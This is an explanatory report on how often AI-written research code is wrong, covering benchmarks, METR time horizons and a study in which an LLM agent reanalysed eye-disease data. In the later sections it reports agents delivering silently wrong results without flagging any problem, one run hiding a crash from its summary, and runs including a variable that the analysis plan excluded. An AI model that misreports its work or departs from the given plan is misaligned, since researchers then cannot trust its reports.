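# Reliability of AI-generated code in research: bugs, security flaws and the limits of review

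## What is research code, and how can it fail?

Research code is computer code whose output supports a scientific claim. It may be a twenty-line script that cleans a survey file and fits a regression, a pipeline that runs an experiment, or a climate model of 400,000 lines. Scientists write much of it themselves, and many widely used research tools began as the code behind a single paper, as OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* points out. In recent years, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs) to write it. These are programs trained on text that write text, including code, on request. Such code is reliable if it computes what the researcher meant it to compute and is safe to run.

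### From request to result

Suppose a researcher has a folder of survey files and wants to know whether night-shift workers sleep less than day workers of the same age. The researcher asks an LLM in a chat window, and it replies with a program. The researcher copies the program, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat.

A coding agent is an LLM with tools for reading and editing files, running programs and acting on the results over many steps, so it does the copying and running itself. Given the same question, an agent lists the folder, opens the files to see what the columns contain, then writes, saves and runs a script. If the script stops with an error, the LLM receives the message, edits the script and tries again. Once the script finishes, the agent reads the numbers, perhaps draws a figure, and writes a paragraph that answers the question.

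An error message prompts a repair, but a wrong coefficient looks just like a right one, so it can go unnoticed unless the agent or the researcher checks it against something else. The agent has also made choices that the request left open, such as who counts as a night-shift worker and how to handle blank answers. A researcher who reads only the final paragraph will not see those choices. Some products record them. The workbench in Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists* (2026) attaches a history of how the agent made each output, but somebody still has to read that history.

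How many researchers work this way depends on the field and on what is counted. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use AI every day, though often for tasks other than coding. In a 2024 survey of over 6,000 researchers at two large German research organisations, 43.2% reported using AI to write code. The most useful count for coding agents is Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That last share ranged from 39% of economists to 4% of education researchers. Among the agent users, 97% had AI write code.

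That 20% could be too high or too low. Anthropic recruited people by offering access to its own product, which probably attracted enthusiasts. But the question covered only command-line tools, and agents have improved a good deal since March.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions with Claude, the company's LLM, and 48.1% of those with Claude Code, its coding agent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). By contrast, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, a general chatbot.

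### Crashes, silent errors and vulnerabilities

Two lines of Python are enough to show each way in which a program can fail. The mildest failure is a crash, because nobody can mistake it for a result:

```python
ages = [34, 51, "n/a"]
mean_age = sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

Python cannot add a number to a piece of text, so it stops at the second line and prints an error, and the researcher loses a minute.

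A silent error is a mistake that lets the program finish normally and return a plausible but wrong result. Suppose the survey file marks a missing age with the number 99, a common habit:

```python
ages = [34, 51, 99]
mean_age = sum(ages) / len(ages)
```

The program now runs and gives a mean age of 61.3, but the two people who stated their age have a mean of 42.5. With only three people in the data, somebody might notice the error. In a large survey where the true mean is about 45 and one age in fifty is missing, the same error would shift the mean by roughly a year, which would be easy to miss.

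In *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) collects subtler examples from machine learning. Researchers in this field fit a model to one part of their data (the training set) and evaluate it on the rest (the test set). Before fitting, they usually rescale the numbers by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the code computes that mean from all the data, information about the test set leaks into training, and the model's test score may be too high. In another case, a published program accepted a random seed, the starting number meant to make a random split of the data repeatable, but never used it. Anyone who reran the program with the same seed would get a different split, with no indication of why.

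Insecure code is a separate matter, because its answers can all be correct. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone read, change or run what they should not:

```python
formula = input("Formula: ")
print(eval(formula))
```

Someone who types `2 * 21` sees 42, but `eval` runs any Python expression it receives, including one that deletes the data folder or prints the laboratory's passwords. This hardly matters on a researcher's own laptop, since the only person typing could delete the folder anyway. Once the laboratory puts the same two lines behind a public web page, every visitor can run such expressions, and no test of the arithmetic would reveal the problem.

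### Why research code is hard to check

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which is a way to determine the correct output. This is easy when the right answers are already known, as with the example in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For most real programs, the answers are not already known, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. This is called the oracle problem. In her classic 1982 statement of the problem, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" if no oracle exists for them, or if finding the right answer some other way is too difficult to be practical.

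Such programs are common in research, since people usually run large simulations to get answers they don't already have. Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies, all from before 2013, and found that the oracle problem takes several forms. Some scientific models have no single correct output for a given input, so an expert has to judge the result. Computers also round numbers, so even a correct program's output will differ slightly from an exact calculation. The tester has to choose how much difference to tolerate, and a generous tolerance can hide a fault. Some simulations take so long to run that thorough testing is impractical.

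A strange result is also hard to interpret, because it might be a discovery, a defect in the theory, or a bug such as a loop that stops one step too early. Kanewala and Bieman found that scientists tend to treat the code and the model it implements as one thing, so they test the code to judge the model. They mention scientists who thought they had to change the physics in their model but later found that the problem was a small fault in the code. If a fault produces the result they expect, scientists have no reason to look for it.

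A specification would help with this. It states, separately from the code, what the code must do, but researchers often cannot write one in advance. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) describes scientists discovering the requirements while the software and the science develop together. A researcher looks at the first plot, drops some outliers, changes the outcome variable and splits a group in two. After a dozen such changes, the script contains decisions that no document records. If the researcher tested the script at all, they probably used the original problem, and passing that test is weak evidence that the script will work on the next dataset.

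Many people who write research code have never learned how to test software. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2014 survey of 417 UK academics, in which 56% wrote their own software and one in five of those had no training in how to do it. Samsonau cites a later survey of 868 scientists who program, most of whom called their training inadequate. There are an estimated 10,000 professional research software engineers for a research community of millions. Most scientists check code alone, typically by running it and looking at the output.

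### Errors before AI

These problems predate LLMs. In the early 1990s Les Hatton, a British software researcher, ran two large experiments on the code that scientists and engineers were using. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports both.

One of them examined source code without running it. Companies, government agencies and universities submitted 55 packages written in Fortran and 68 in C, about five million lines in total, from fields ranging from nuclear engineering to medical systems. All were in regular use, and their developers considered them fully tested. An automatic tool searched for misuses of the language that were likely to cause a failure sooner or later, such as reading a variable before it had been given a value. It found about 12 serious faults per 1,000 executable lines of Fortran. For C, the paper's conclusions give 8, although one of its tables implies about 5. The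 tool also found faults in the interfaces, where one part of a program passes values to another, at a rate of one in every 7 interfaces in Fortran and one in every 37 in C. Not every such fault does damage, so these counts indicate risk but don't show how many results were wrong.

The other experiment came closer to that question. Oil companies look for oil by sending sound waves into the ground and processing the echoes through about thirty mathematical steps. Because the companies compete, they had written their software separately, often from the same published algorithms. Hatton gave nine of these commercial packages the same data and specified the processing sequence and every setting in a 46-page document. The outputs could be compared at 14 points in the sequence.

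After reading the data from tape, the packages agreed to within 0.001%, or about six significant figures. By the fourth comparison point they differed by around 8%. By the end, where a geologist would start to interpret the picture, they differed by around 100% and agreed to only one significant figure, when the geologists needed two or three. Hatton said that differences of this size could put a 20-million-dollar well in the wrong place.

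Several findings suggest that the software was at fault. One package's results still agreed to four significant figures when it was run on different computers, so hardware could not explain much of the loss of agreement. Some outputs were shifted by one or two positions in time, which is typical of a program that counts from the wrong place in a list. On the several occasions when Hatton reported a discrepancy to a package's developers, they found a fault, and correcting it removed the discrepancy. The problem was not confined to one package, since different packages strayed furthest at different stages. According to the abstract of an earlier paper on the same experiment, reprinted in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021), disagreement grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code.

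These were commercial programs from thirty years ago, so the exact rates are not a reliable guide to modern analysis scripts. Still, every company in the seismic experiment had a quality system and a written testing policy, and most laboratories do not have both.

A case from structural biology shows what a silent error can do to a line of research. Geoffrey Chang's group at the Scripps Research Institute studied MsbA and EmrE, proteins that carry substances across the membranes of bacteria and that matter for drug resistance. To find the shape of a protein, crystallographers shine X-rays through a crystal of it and measure the spots that result. Three whole numbers (*h*, *k*, *l*) label each spot, and a quantity |*F*| gives its strength. Part of the information lies in the small difference between opposite spots:

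Δ = |*F*(*h*, *k*, *l*)| − |*F*(−*h*, −*k*, −*l*)|

A conversion program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two spots, which changed the sign of every difference, from Δ to −Δ, but not its size. The result was a mirror image of the protein.

*Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) tested how visible such an error would have been by deliberately flipping the sign in data from two other proteins. The statistics crystallographers use to judge their progress were almost identical for the correct and flipped data. The error would have been hard to miss in a sharp image, because the spirals in a protein normally turn one way and its mirror image would show them turning the other. Chang's images of MsbA were too blurred to show this clearly.

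The models fitted the data poorly, which Jeffrey considers a warning sign, but the group attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. For one structure, they fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which improved the measured fit but did not make the structure more accurate. Some specialists had doubts from the start but could not say what was wrong. The group published five affected papers in four years, and the error came to light only in September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published the structure of a related protein that did not match. That December, Chang, Roth and colleagues (2006), in *Retraction*, withdrew three papers from *Science*, and two retractions in other journals followed. Gawrylewski, in *Retractions unsettle structural bio*, counted 729 citations of the five papers by other researchers. Chang traced the fault to about ten lines of code and said of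 the software, "I didn't question it then." The crystallographer Tom Terwilliger argued at the time that others could have found the problem, and possibly corrected it, if the journals and databases had required the group to deposit all of its data.

### What a fair comparison would require

People write faulty code too, so an error rate for AI-generated code means little without a human rate for comparison. Hatton's seismic experiment is a good model for measuring one. Everyone worked from the same data, with the same settings and a detailed written specification. The packages disagreed two to seven times as much where the algorithms were less precisely defined, so a study that gave scientists a full protocol and an LLM a one-sentence request would largely measure the difference between the instructions.

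Hatton could show that the packages disagreed, but usually not which one was right. Comparing people and LLMs therefore requires tasks with known answers. The answers can come, for instance, from artificial data with a known effect built in, or from a reference implementation, which is a trusted program for the same task. The comparison also needs a threshold below which differences do not count, because correct programs round numbers differently.

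A study of AI-generated research code should compare the LLM with the scientist who would otherwise have written the script, given the usual time and chance to test it, rather than with a professional software engineer. It would have to assign the tool at random, because researchers who use agents differ from those who don't. In Anthropic's survey, agent users were more often early in their careers and at highly ranked universities. The study would also have to report whether a person checked the AI's code before it was graded, since testing a scientist who works with an agent is different from testing an agent alone.

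Finally, the unit of counting can bias the result. If an LLM writes 200 lines for a task that a scientist does in 100, and each makes one mistake, the LLM has half the error rate per line but the same chance of invalidating the paper. It is better to count the tasks that end in a wrong scientific conclusion, using graders who don't know who or what wrote the code. Studies should also report the model's name and version with the error rate, because a rate measured on an LLM from 2024 is poor evidence about one from late 2026.

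## How often is generated code wrong?

The error rate of generated code depends on the model, the task and the standard for correctness. Most published rates come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming problems with automated tests. The model writes a program for each problem, and a program counts as correct if it passes all of its tests.

### Pass rates

LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce a correct program one time and a wrong one the next. Benchmark builders therefore often ask for several programs per problem and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* programs is correct. If a model writes *n* programs for a problem and *c* of them are correct, then

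pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The denominator counts every choice of *k* programs and the numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong ones, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* are wrong.

Suppose a model writes ten programs and seven are correct. A program picked at random has a 7 in 10 chance of being correct, so pass@1 is 70%. Only one of the 120 possible sets of three contains no correct program, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120, or about 99%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four programs must include a correct one.

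The rise from 70% to 99% helps only people who can tell which of the three programs are correct. A benchmark uses tests to check this. A researcher who asks for one program has a 30% chance of getting a wrong one, and asking for three may not help much. All three are correct in only 35 of the 120 possible trios, or 29%. In another 70%, some are correct and some are wrong, and the researcher has to work out which. For a one-off analysis with no known answer, pass@1 is the relevant figure.

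### Weak tests

The formula uses the number of correct programs, but a benchmark counts the programs that passed its tests. Suppose the task is to compute the median of a list, and the only test uses the list 1, 2, 3. A program that computes the mean will pass, because the mean and the median are both 2. Adding a test with the list 1, 2, 9 exposes the error, since the median is still 2 but the mean is 4.

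HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, let incorrect programs pass because it had too few tests. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave it about 80 times as many, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) also cites work that found incorrect tests and incorrect reference solutions in HumanEval. An incorrect test can fail a correct program, so a benchmark score can be too low as well as too high.

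Even strong models sometimes write code that passes a small set of tests but fails a larger one. On *OJBench* (2025), a benchmark of competition problems, every model's score fell as the number of tests grew. These models included some of the best reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The more recent *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports the effect of adding automatically generated tests to the original ones for 257 problems. The share of wrong solutions that passed every test fell for 120 of those problems. It must have stayed the same for the other 137, because adding a test cannot make more wrong solutions pass.

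Extra tests can also reject correct programs, for instance if a test is ambiguous or requires something the problem didn't specify. The paper's sensible rule of thumb is that if several different tests reject the same family of solutions, the solutions probably share a bug. If one isolated test rejects many solutions that had already proved correct, the test is more likely to be wrong.

Most research scripts face much weaker tests than these. A scientist who runs a script and looks at the output will accept a mean in place of a median whenever the number seems reasonable. Benchmark problems are also specified fairly exactly, while research problems often aren't. A benchmark pass rate therefore probably overstates how often scripts for real analyses are right.

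### What kinds of error occur

A pass rate doesn't show what went wrong in the programs that failed. *Unreliable in Practice* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined 86,726 generated programs that failed to compile or crashed. Compiling translates source code into a form the computer can run, and it fails if the code breaks the rules of the language or refers to something that does not exist. Seven models wrote the programs in C, C++, Java and Rust as answers to 1,651 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 52,669 did not compile and 34,057 crashed during testing.

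The collection contains only failures, so these counts show which kinds of failure occur but are little guide to the error rate. The collection also excludes the errors that should worry a researcher most, silent ones in which a program runs to the end but gives a wrong answer, because classifying them would have required judging what each program was supposed to do.

Many of the errors were elementary. In C++, 57% of the compilation errors came from a missing import, a line that tells the compiler where to find a standard function or type. Crashes in C, C++ and Java most often came from trying to read a position outside a list.

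Most of the seven models were small or already old. GPT-oss-120b, which is larger and more recent, produced 102 C++ programs that did not compile, compared with 2,486 from Qwen2.5 14B on the same problems. Only one of the 102 lacked an import. The models also had no tools, whereas a coding agent can run the compiler and correct these errors before anyone sees them. Such elementary errors are probably a small share of the faults in generated code today.

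The findings on integer overflow matter more for research. Many languages store a whole number in a fixed amount of memory, and the largest number that fits in one common size is 2,147,483,647. In Java, multiplying 50,000 by 50,000 at that size gives −1,794,967,296, with no error message. Rust stops the program instead, in the mode that programmers use during development. Overflow caused 44% of the crashes in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in each of the other three languages.

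The same models were solving the same problems, so they presumably made similar mistakes in the other languages, where the programs kept running with a wrong number. Python's ordinary integers grow as needed, so they do not overflow. Integers in arrays from NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, have a fixed size and can overflow silently.

Nogueira and colleagues also tested repair by showing the models what had gone wrong and letting them try again, up to twice. Fewer than one in ten of the programs that had crashed went on to pass every test. Another 20% to 34%, depending on the type of crash, ran to the end but gave a wrong answer, so the repair had replaced a crash with a silent error.

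Current agents repair code far better than these models did, but they still need a test that checks the result to find bugs that produce no error message.

The survey by Gao and colleagues gives a wider view, because it also covers studies of wrong outputs. It brings together 126 peer-reviewed studies, the latest from June 2026, and sorts the bugs they report into categories:

| Category | What it covers | Share of studies that report it |
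|---|---|---|
| Functional | Wrong output or the wrong feature | 83% |
| Stability | Poor error handling, slow code, code that is hard to maintain | 59% |
| Syntax | Code that breaks the rules of the language | 48% |
| System | Problems with memory, files, databases or configuration | Under 30% |
| Test | Faults in the test code itself | 9% |

These are shares of studies, and the shares of bugs could look quite different. A study that found one syntax error counts the same as one that found a thousand, and researchers report only what they looked for. The survey leaves out work that is mainly about security, and 85% of its studies tested a GPT model, while fewer than 10% tested Claude or Gemini. Its percentages show that most studies of generated code found code that runs but behaves wrongly, but they don't measure how likely a given script is to contain a functional bug.

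In one example, a lease agreement gave all its amounts in US dollars, but the program that an LLM wrote from it treated them as amounts of Ether, a cryptocurrency. A similar error could easily occur in a data analysis, and confusing two units would not normally make a program crash.

Gao and colleagues also cite a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use LLMs. They found syntax errors the easiest to fix. Misunderstandings of the request were harder to fix than other bugs, since they often meant writing a new prompt or reworking much of the code by hand.

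### AI and human pull requests

The studies that come closest to a fair comparison with people cover commercial and open-source software, where programmers submit each change as a pull request for others to review before it enters the code base. The figure people usually quote comes from the company CodeRabbit, which reported 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones.

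CodeRabbit sells an AI tool that reviews pull requests, so it benefits if people worry about AI-written code. The figure could still be right, but 1.7 times as many issues need not mean 1.7 times as many bugs, because an issue in a code review can be anything from a wrong result to an awkward variable name. Programmers also choose which jobs to give to an AI, so the ratio may partly reflect differences in the work.

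Some evidence from outside the company addresses the narrower question of whether maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes tests. The SWE-bench benchmark uses tests to judge whether an AI's change fixes a real problem from an open-source project. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the AI-written pull requests that had passed those tests, citing code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

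Passing the tests was not enough to make a change acceptable. But maintainers can reject code that computes the right answer, and they turn down many human-written changes too, so the rejection rate does not show that the AI's code was wrong more often than a person's.

Neither result establishes how often generated research code is wrong. A scientist who writes a script alone usually has no maintainer to reject it, and style matters less in a script that will run only a few times.

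### Longer tasks

Contest problems are short and self-contained. The best-known measure for longer work is the 50% time horizon, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate.

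A published error rate can be out of date within months because models are improving so quickly. METR (2026) estimated that AI time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, double every six to seven months over the long run, but they grew faster after March 2025, about sixfold in nine months. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that progress was still rapid and had become harder to measure.

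The individual horizons are rough estimates. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single horizon.

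Equal proportional increases in task length do not add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

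Results from everyday work are less impressive than these horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how coding agents perform in the company's own AI research. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

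*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at a stricter 80% success rate. Extrapolating METR's results gives the best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The gap is partly a matter of definition. Naam projected the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability, so it is not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the jobs staff give an agent may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the success rate. The tasks differ too. METR's are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can grade, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges the work as a whole.

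For a researcher, fitting a named statistical model to a clean file with every variable defined resembles a METR task. Cleaning ten years of survey files with undocumented codes is more like the work inside OpenAI, and METR's long time horizons are a poor guide to it.

### What a 50% threshold means for one result

Half the time is a low standard for a program that supports a scientific claim. METR's curve also gives the task length for any other success rate. If *h* is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then, as METR (2026) sets out, the task length for a success rate *p* is

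*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These figures imply that β is about 0.81, and the formula then gives less than 4 minutes at 95% success.

If a model with a 12-hour horizon had a curve of the same slope, its 80% horizon would be a little over 2 hours, and it would still fail about 12% of one-hour tasks. This is only an illustration, since newer models may have a different slope. METR also warns against reading too much into the ends of the curve. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with mistakes in far fewer than 1% of them. In plenty of research code, errors have serious consequences and are hard to check for. According to METR, some tasks, particularly ones like this,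 are only worth handing to an AI if it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again can help with a task in the mixed group but not with one it always fails, and a researcher who has no known answer to check against cannot easily tell which kind of task it is.

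The threshold also doesn't mean that the AI is half as reliable as a person, because the horizon doesn't measure how often people fail. METR calculates human times mostly from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Even a perfectly measured success rate describes a large group of tasks, but the researcher has one script that has already run and produced a plausible number. How far to trust that number depends on how the script was checked as well as on which model wrote it. In a made-up example, an LLM writes 100 scripts and gets 20 wrong. Half of the wrong ones crash or give absurd results, so the researcher throws them away. Of the 90 that remain, 10 are wrong, or about 11%.

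A test that catches nine of those ten and passes every correct script leaves one wrong script among 81, or about 1.2%. A much better model might get only 4 scripts in 100 wrong, 2 of them obviously. Without the test, 2 of its remaining 98 scripts would be wrong, or about 2%. In this example, the weaker model with a good test is safer.

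## How often does a generated analysis run cleanly and give a wrong result?

The example above assumed that half of all wrong scripts crash or give absurd results and the other half mislead people. The misleading share seems to be larger for agents that analyse data. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 runs in which an agent scored zero. In 405 of them (70%), the agent delivered a normal-looking but wrong result and reported no problem.

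The agent DS-STAR, which repeatedly checks and revises its own plan, ran on the LLM DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one task, it had to put two top-five rankings side by side. It joined the lists without specifying how to match their rows, so the program paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another task, it joined two tables by year, and the program dropped a year that had no match without warning.

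The 70% is a share of failed runs, not of all the agent's analyses. The agent attempted 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks and gave silently wrong answers on 405 of them, or 38%. It delivered nothing on 84 tasks, so 42% of the 970 answers it did deliver were silently wrong. The 42% matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer the agent has given. It is a minimum, because the audit covered only answers that scored zero and some tasks award partial marks.

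DS-STAR, the best of the six existing agents in the comparison, either gave no answer or made a silent error on 46% of the tasks. The worst of the six did so on 83%.

### One eye-disease dataset, 27 runs

Benchmark scores measure how often such errors occur, but they don't show how the errors affect a real study. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 redo a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for neovascular age-related macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels damage central vision. The original researchers had published their data and script, so Wu and colleagues could compare the LLM's numbers with known results.

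The researchers gave the LLM three levels of guidance, with nine runs at each. At the first level, it received only the data and had to propose research questions. At the second, it received the aims of the study and had to write a statistical plan and carry it out. At the third, it received a detailed plan to follow. Each level used three versions of the product three times each: Chat, an ordinary conversation; Code, an agent that writes and runs scripts; and Cowork, an agent with more freedom to choose its own methods. The 18 runs at the second and third levels involved an analysis, and 17 of them finished.

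One of the outcomes was the time until an eye could read at least 70 letters on a standard chart. The published analysis used a Cox model, a common method for data on how long something takes to happen, and found a hazard ratio of 1.434 for every five letters of starting vision. In other words, eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached the 70-letter mark at a rate about 43% higher. The 18 runs compare with it as follows:

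| Runs | Eyes in the analysis | Hazard ratio per five letters |
|---|---|---|
| Published analysis | 5,978 | 1.434 |
| Aims only, Chat and Code (6 runs) | 5,794 in all six | About 1.44 in five, reported as 1.075 per letter; one script crashed |
| Aims only, Cowork (3 runs) | 5,978; 5,978; 5,794 | 1.427; 1.329; 1.427 |
| Full plan, Chat (3 runs) | 5,978 in all three | 1.260; 1.219; about 1.430 |
| Full plan, Code (3 runs) | 5,978 in all three | 1.264; 1.436; about 1.430 |
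| Full plan, Cowork (3 runs) | 5,978; 5,809; no result | 1.433; 1.261; no result |

Given only the aims, all six Chat and Code runs and one Cowork run dropped 184 eyes from the analysis. Wu and colleagues traced the loss in the six Chat and Code runs to a strict inequality. For example, `score > 70` excludes everyone with a score of exactly 70, while `score >= 70` includes them, and both filters run without an error. The same mistake occurred in separate sessions, so repeating the analysis would not have exposed it.

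The main results did not reveal that eyes were missing. The median time to reach 70 letters was 2.03 or 2.04 years whether or not the run had lost them. When Wu and colleagues asked the LLM about the study in sessions without any files, it gave the correct published count of 5,978, perhaps with help from a web search. But the summaries of the faulty runs still reported the 5,794 that their code had computed.

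Five of the six Chat and Code runs also reported the hazard ratio per letter, as 1.075, instead of per five letters. This value is correct, because effects multiply in a Cox model and 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44, which matches the published 1.434 to within rounding. The missing eyes therefore barely affected this result. But eye researchers conventionally use five-letter steps, and a reader who assumed that 1.075 was the ratio for five letters would think the difference was 7.5% instead of about 44%.

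The detailed plan specified which eyes to include, and this prevented most of the cohort errors. (Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with the plan had the right number of eyes, but their table gives a different number, 5,809, for one run.) However, all eight completed runs made a new error by including the number of injections in the Cox model, even though the plan explicitly excluded it and explained why. An eye that improves slowly has more time to receive injections, so adjusting for their number can distort the estimated effect of starting vision.

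With the extra variable included, the hazard ratio stayed within half a per cent of the published one in four of the eight runs. In the other four it fell to between 1.219 and 1.264, which reduces the apparent advantage of five extra letters from 43% to between 22% and 26%. A researcher who did not know the published result would have no obvious reason to doubt the lower figures.

In one of those four runs, Cowork also cut the follow-up period into too many intervals after switching from R to Python, which produced 83,088 rows of data instead of the 35,949 in the published analysis. This inflated the concordance, the share of comparable pairs of eyes for which a model correctly predicts which eye will reach the mark first (0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect). The concordance was 0.867 instead of 0.749, so the faulty model looked better than the correct one. Wu and colleagues judged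 the error undetectable from the model's output alone.

The same run also reversed the direction of another result. According to its summary, eyes with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time. The summary described this as paradoxical and included an explanation.

The LLM was wrong in 71% of the 17 completed analyses by one standard and 12% by another. The stricter standard required the published number of eyes and a hazard ratio within 1% of the published one. Only 5 analyses met it, and 4 of those included the injection count, contrary to the plan. The other standard counts only clinically meaningful errors in the written conclusions, which Wu and colleagues found in two runs. One was the reversed result, and the other declared one drug superior on an outcome for which the original study had found no difference. This standard is lenient, since an analysis can meet it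 with a hazard ratio that understates an effect by 40% or more.

### Good plans and faulty code

Reading the plan instead of the code would not have caught such errors in the nine runs where the LLM wrote its own plan. The two best plans led to two of the worst analyses. One called for treating starting vision as a continuous variable in five-letter steps, but the script treated it as a set of categories and crashed. The LLM corrected the script and reran it, without mentioning the crash in its summary. The other plan explicitly excluded the injection count, but the code included it, giving a hazard ratio of 1.329.

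The least specific of the nine plans led to an analysis with the right number of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. Nine plans are too few to establish that planning makes no difference, but anyone who judged the analyses by their plans would have approved the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues recommend comparing the model formula in the code with the plan, line by line.

The published analysis was itself flawed, so a run that matched its numbers exactly would have had the same flaws. A Cox model assumes that a hazard ratio stays constant throughout follow-up, and Wu and colleagues found that several important variables, including starting vision, broke this assumption. The original script also ignored which eyes belonged to the same patient, which can make results look more certain than they are. The LLM's analyses had the same gaps. Only one run mentioned the Cox assumption, and none tested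 it. When Wu and colleagues later told the LLM to run such checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to do them but usually needed to be told.

The study tested one LLM, which was not Anthropic's strongest at the time, on one dataset that people had already cleaned. No human analysts did the same tasks, so the study has no human error rate for comparison.

### Error rates on statistical tasks

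Wider tests suggest that the eye study's result was not a fluke, although their rates are hard to interpret. *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested nine LLMs on 404 questions from 18 areas of statistics. GPT-5.1 answered 68.6% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the open models, answered 60.6%.

About half of the questions came with data to analyse, and all nine LLMs did worse on these than on the others. The models could call 35 ready-made statistical functions instead of writing an analysis from scratch, but they had to choose the right function and settings and interpret the output correctly.

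The benchmark's scores are a poor estimate of today's error rate for two reasons. The LLMs tested date from 2025 or earlier. Zhu and colleagues also rewrote questions that two older LLMs had both answered correctly, and kept them mainly if at least one of the two then failed. This reduces the chance that an LLM has memorised the answers, but it also selects for difficult questions.

The software around an LLM can affect accuracy as much as the LLM itself. On the questions with data, the same model, DeepSeek-V3, got 53.5% right in the basic set-up and 85.4% in an agent framework called CrewAI.

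Zhu and colleagues also examined 38 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got wrong and Qwen2.5-72B got right. They attributed 74% of the failures to statistical mistakes, such as choosing the wrong test or misreading a p-value, and 26% to engineering mistakes, such as passing a function the wrong type of value. Engineering mistakes like this often stop the program, but a badly chosen test runs without an error.

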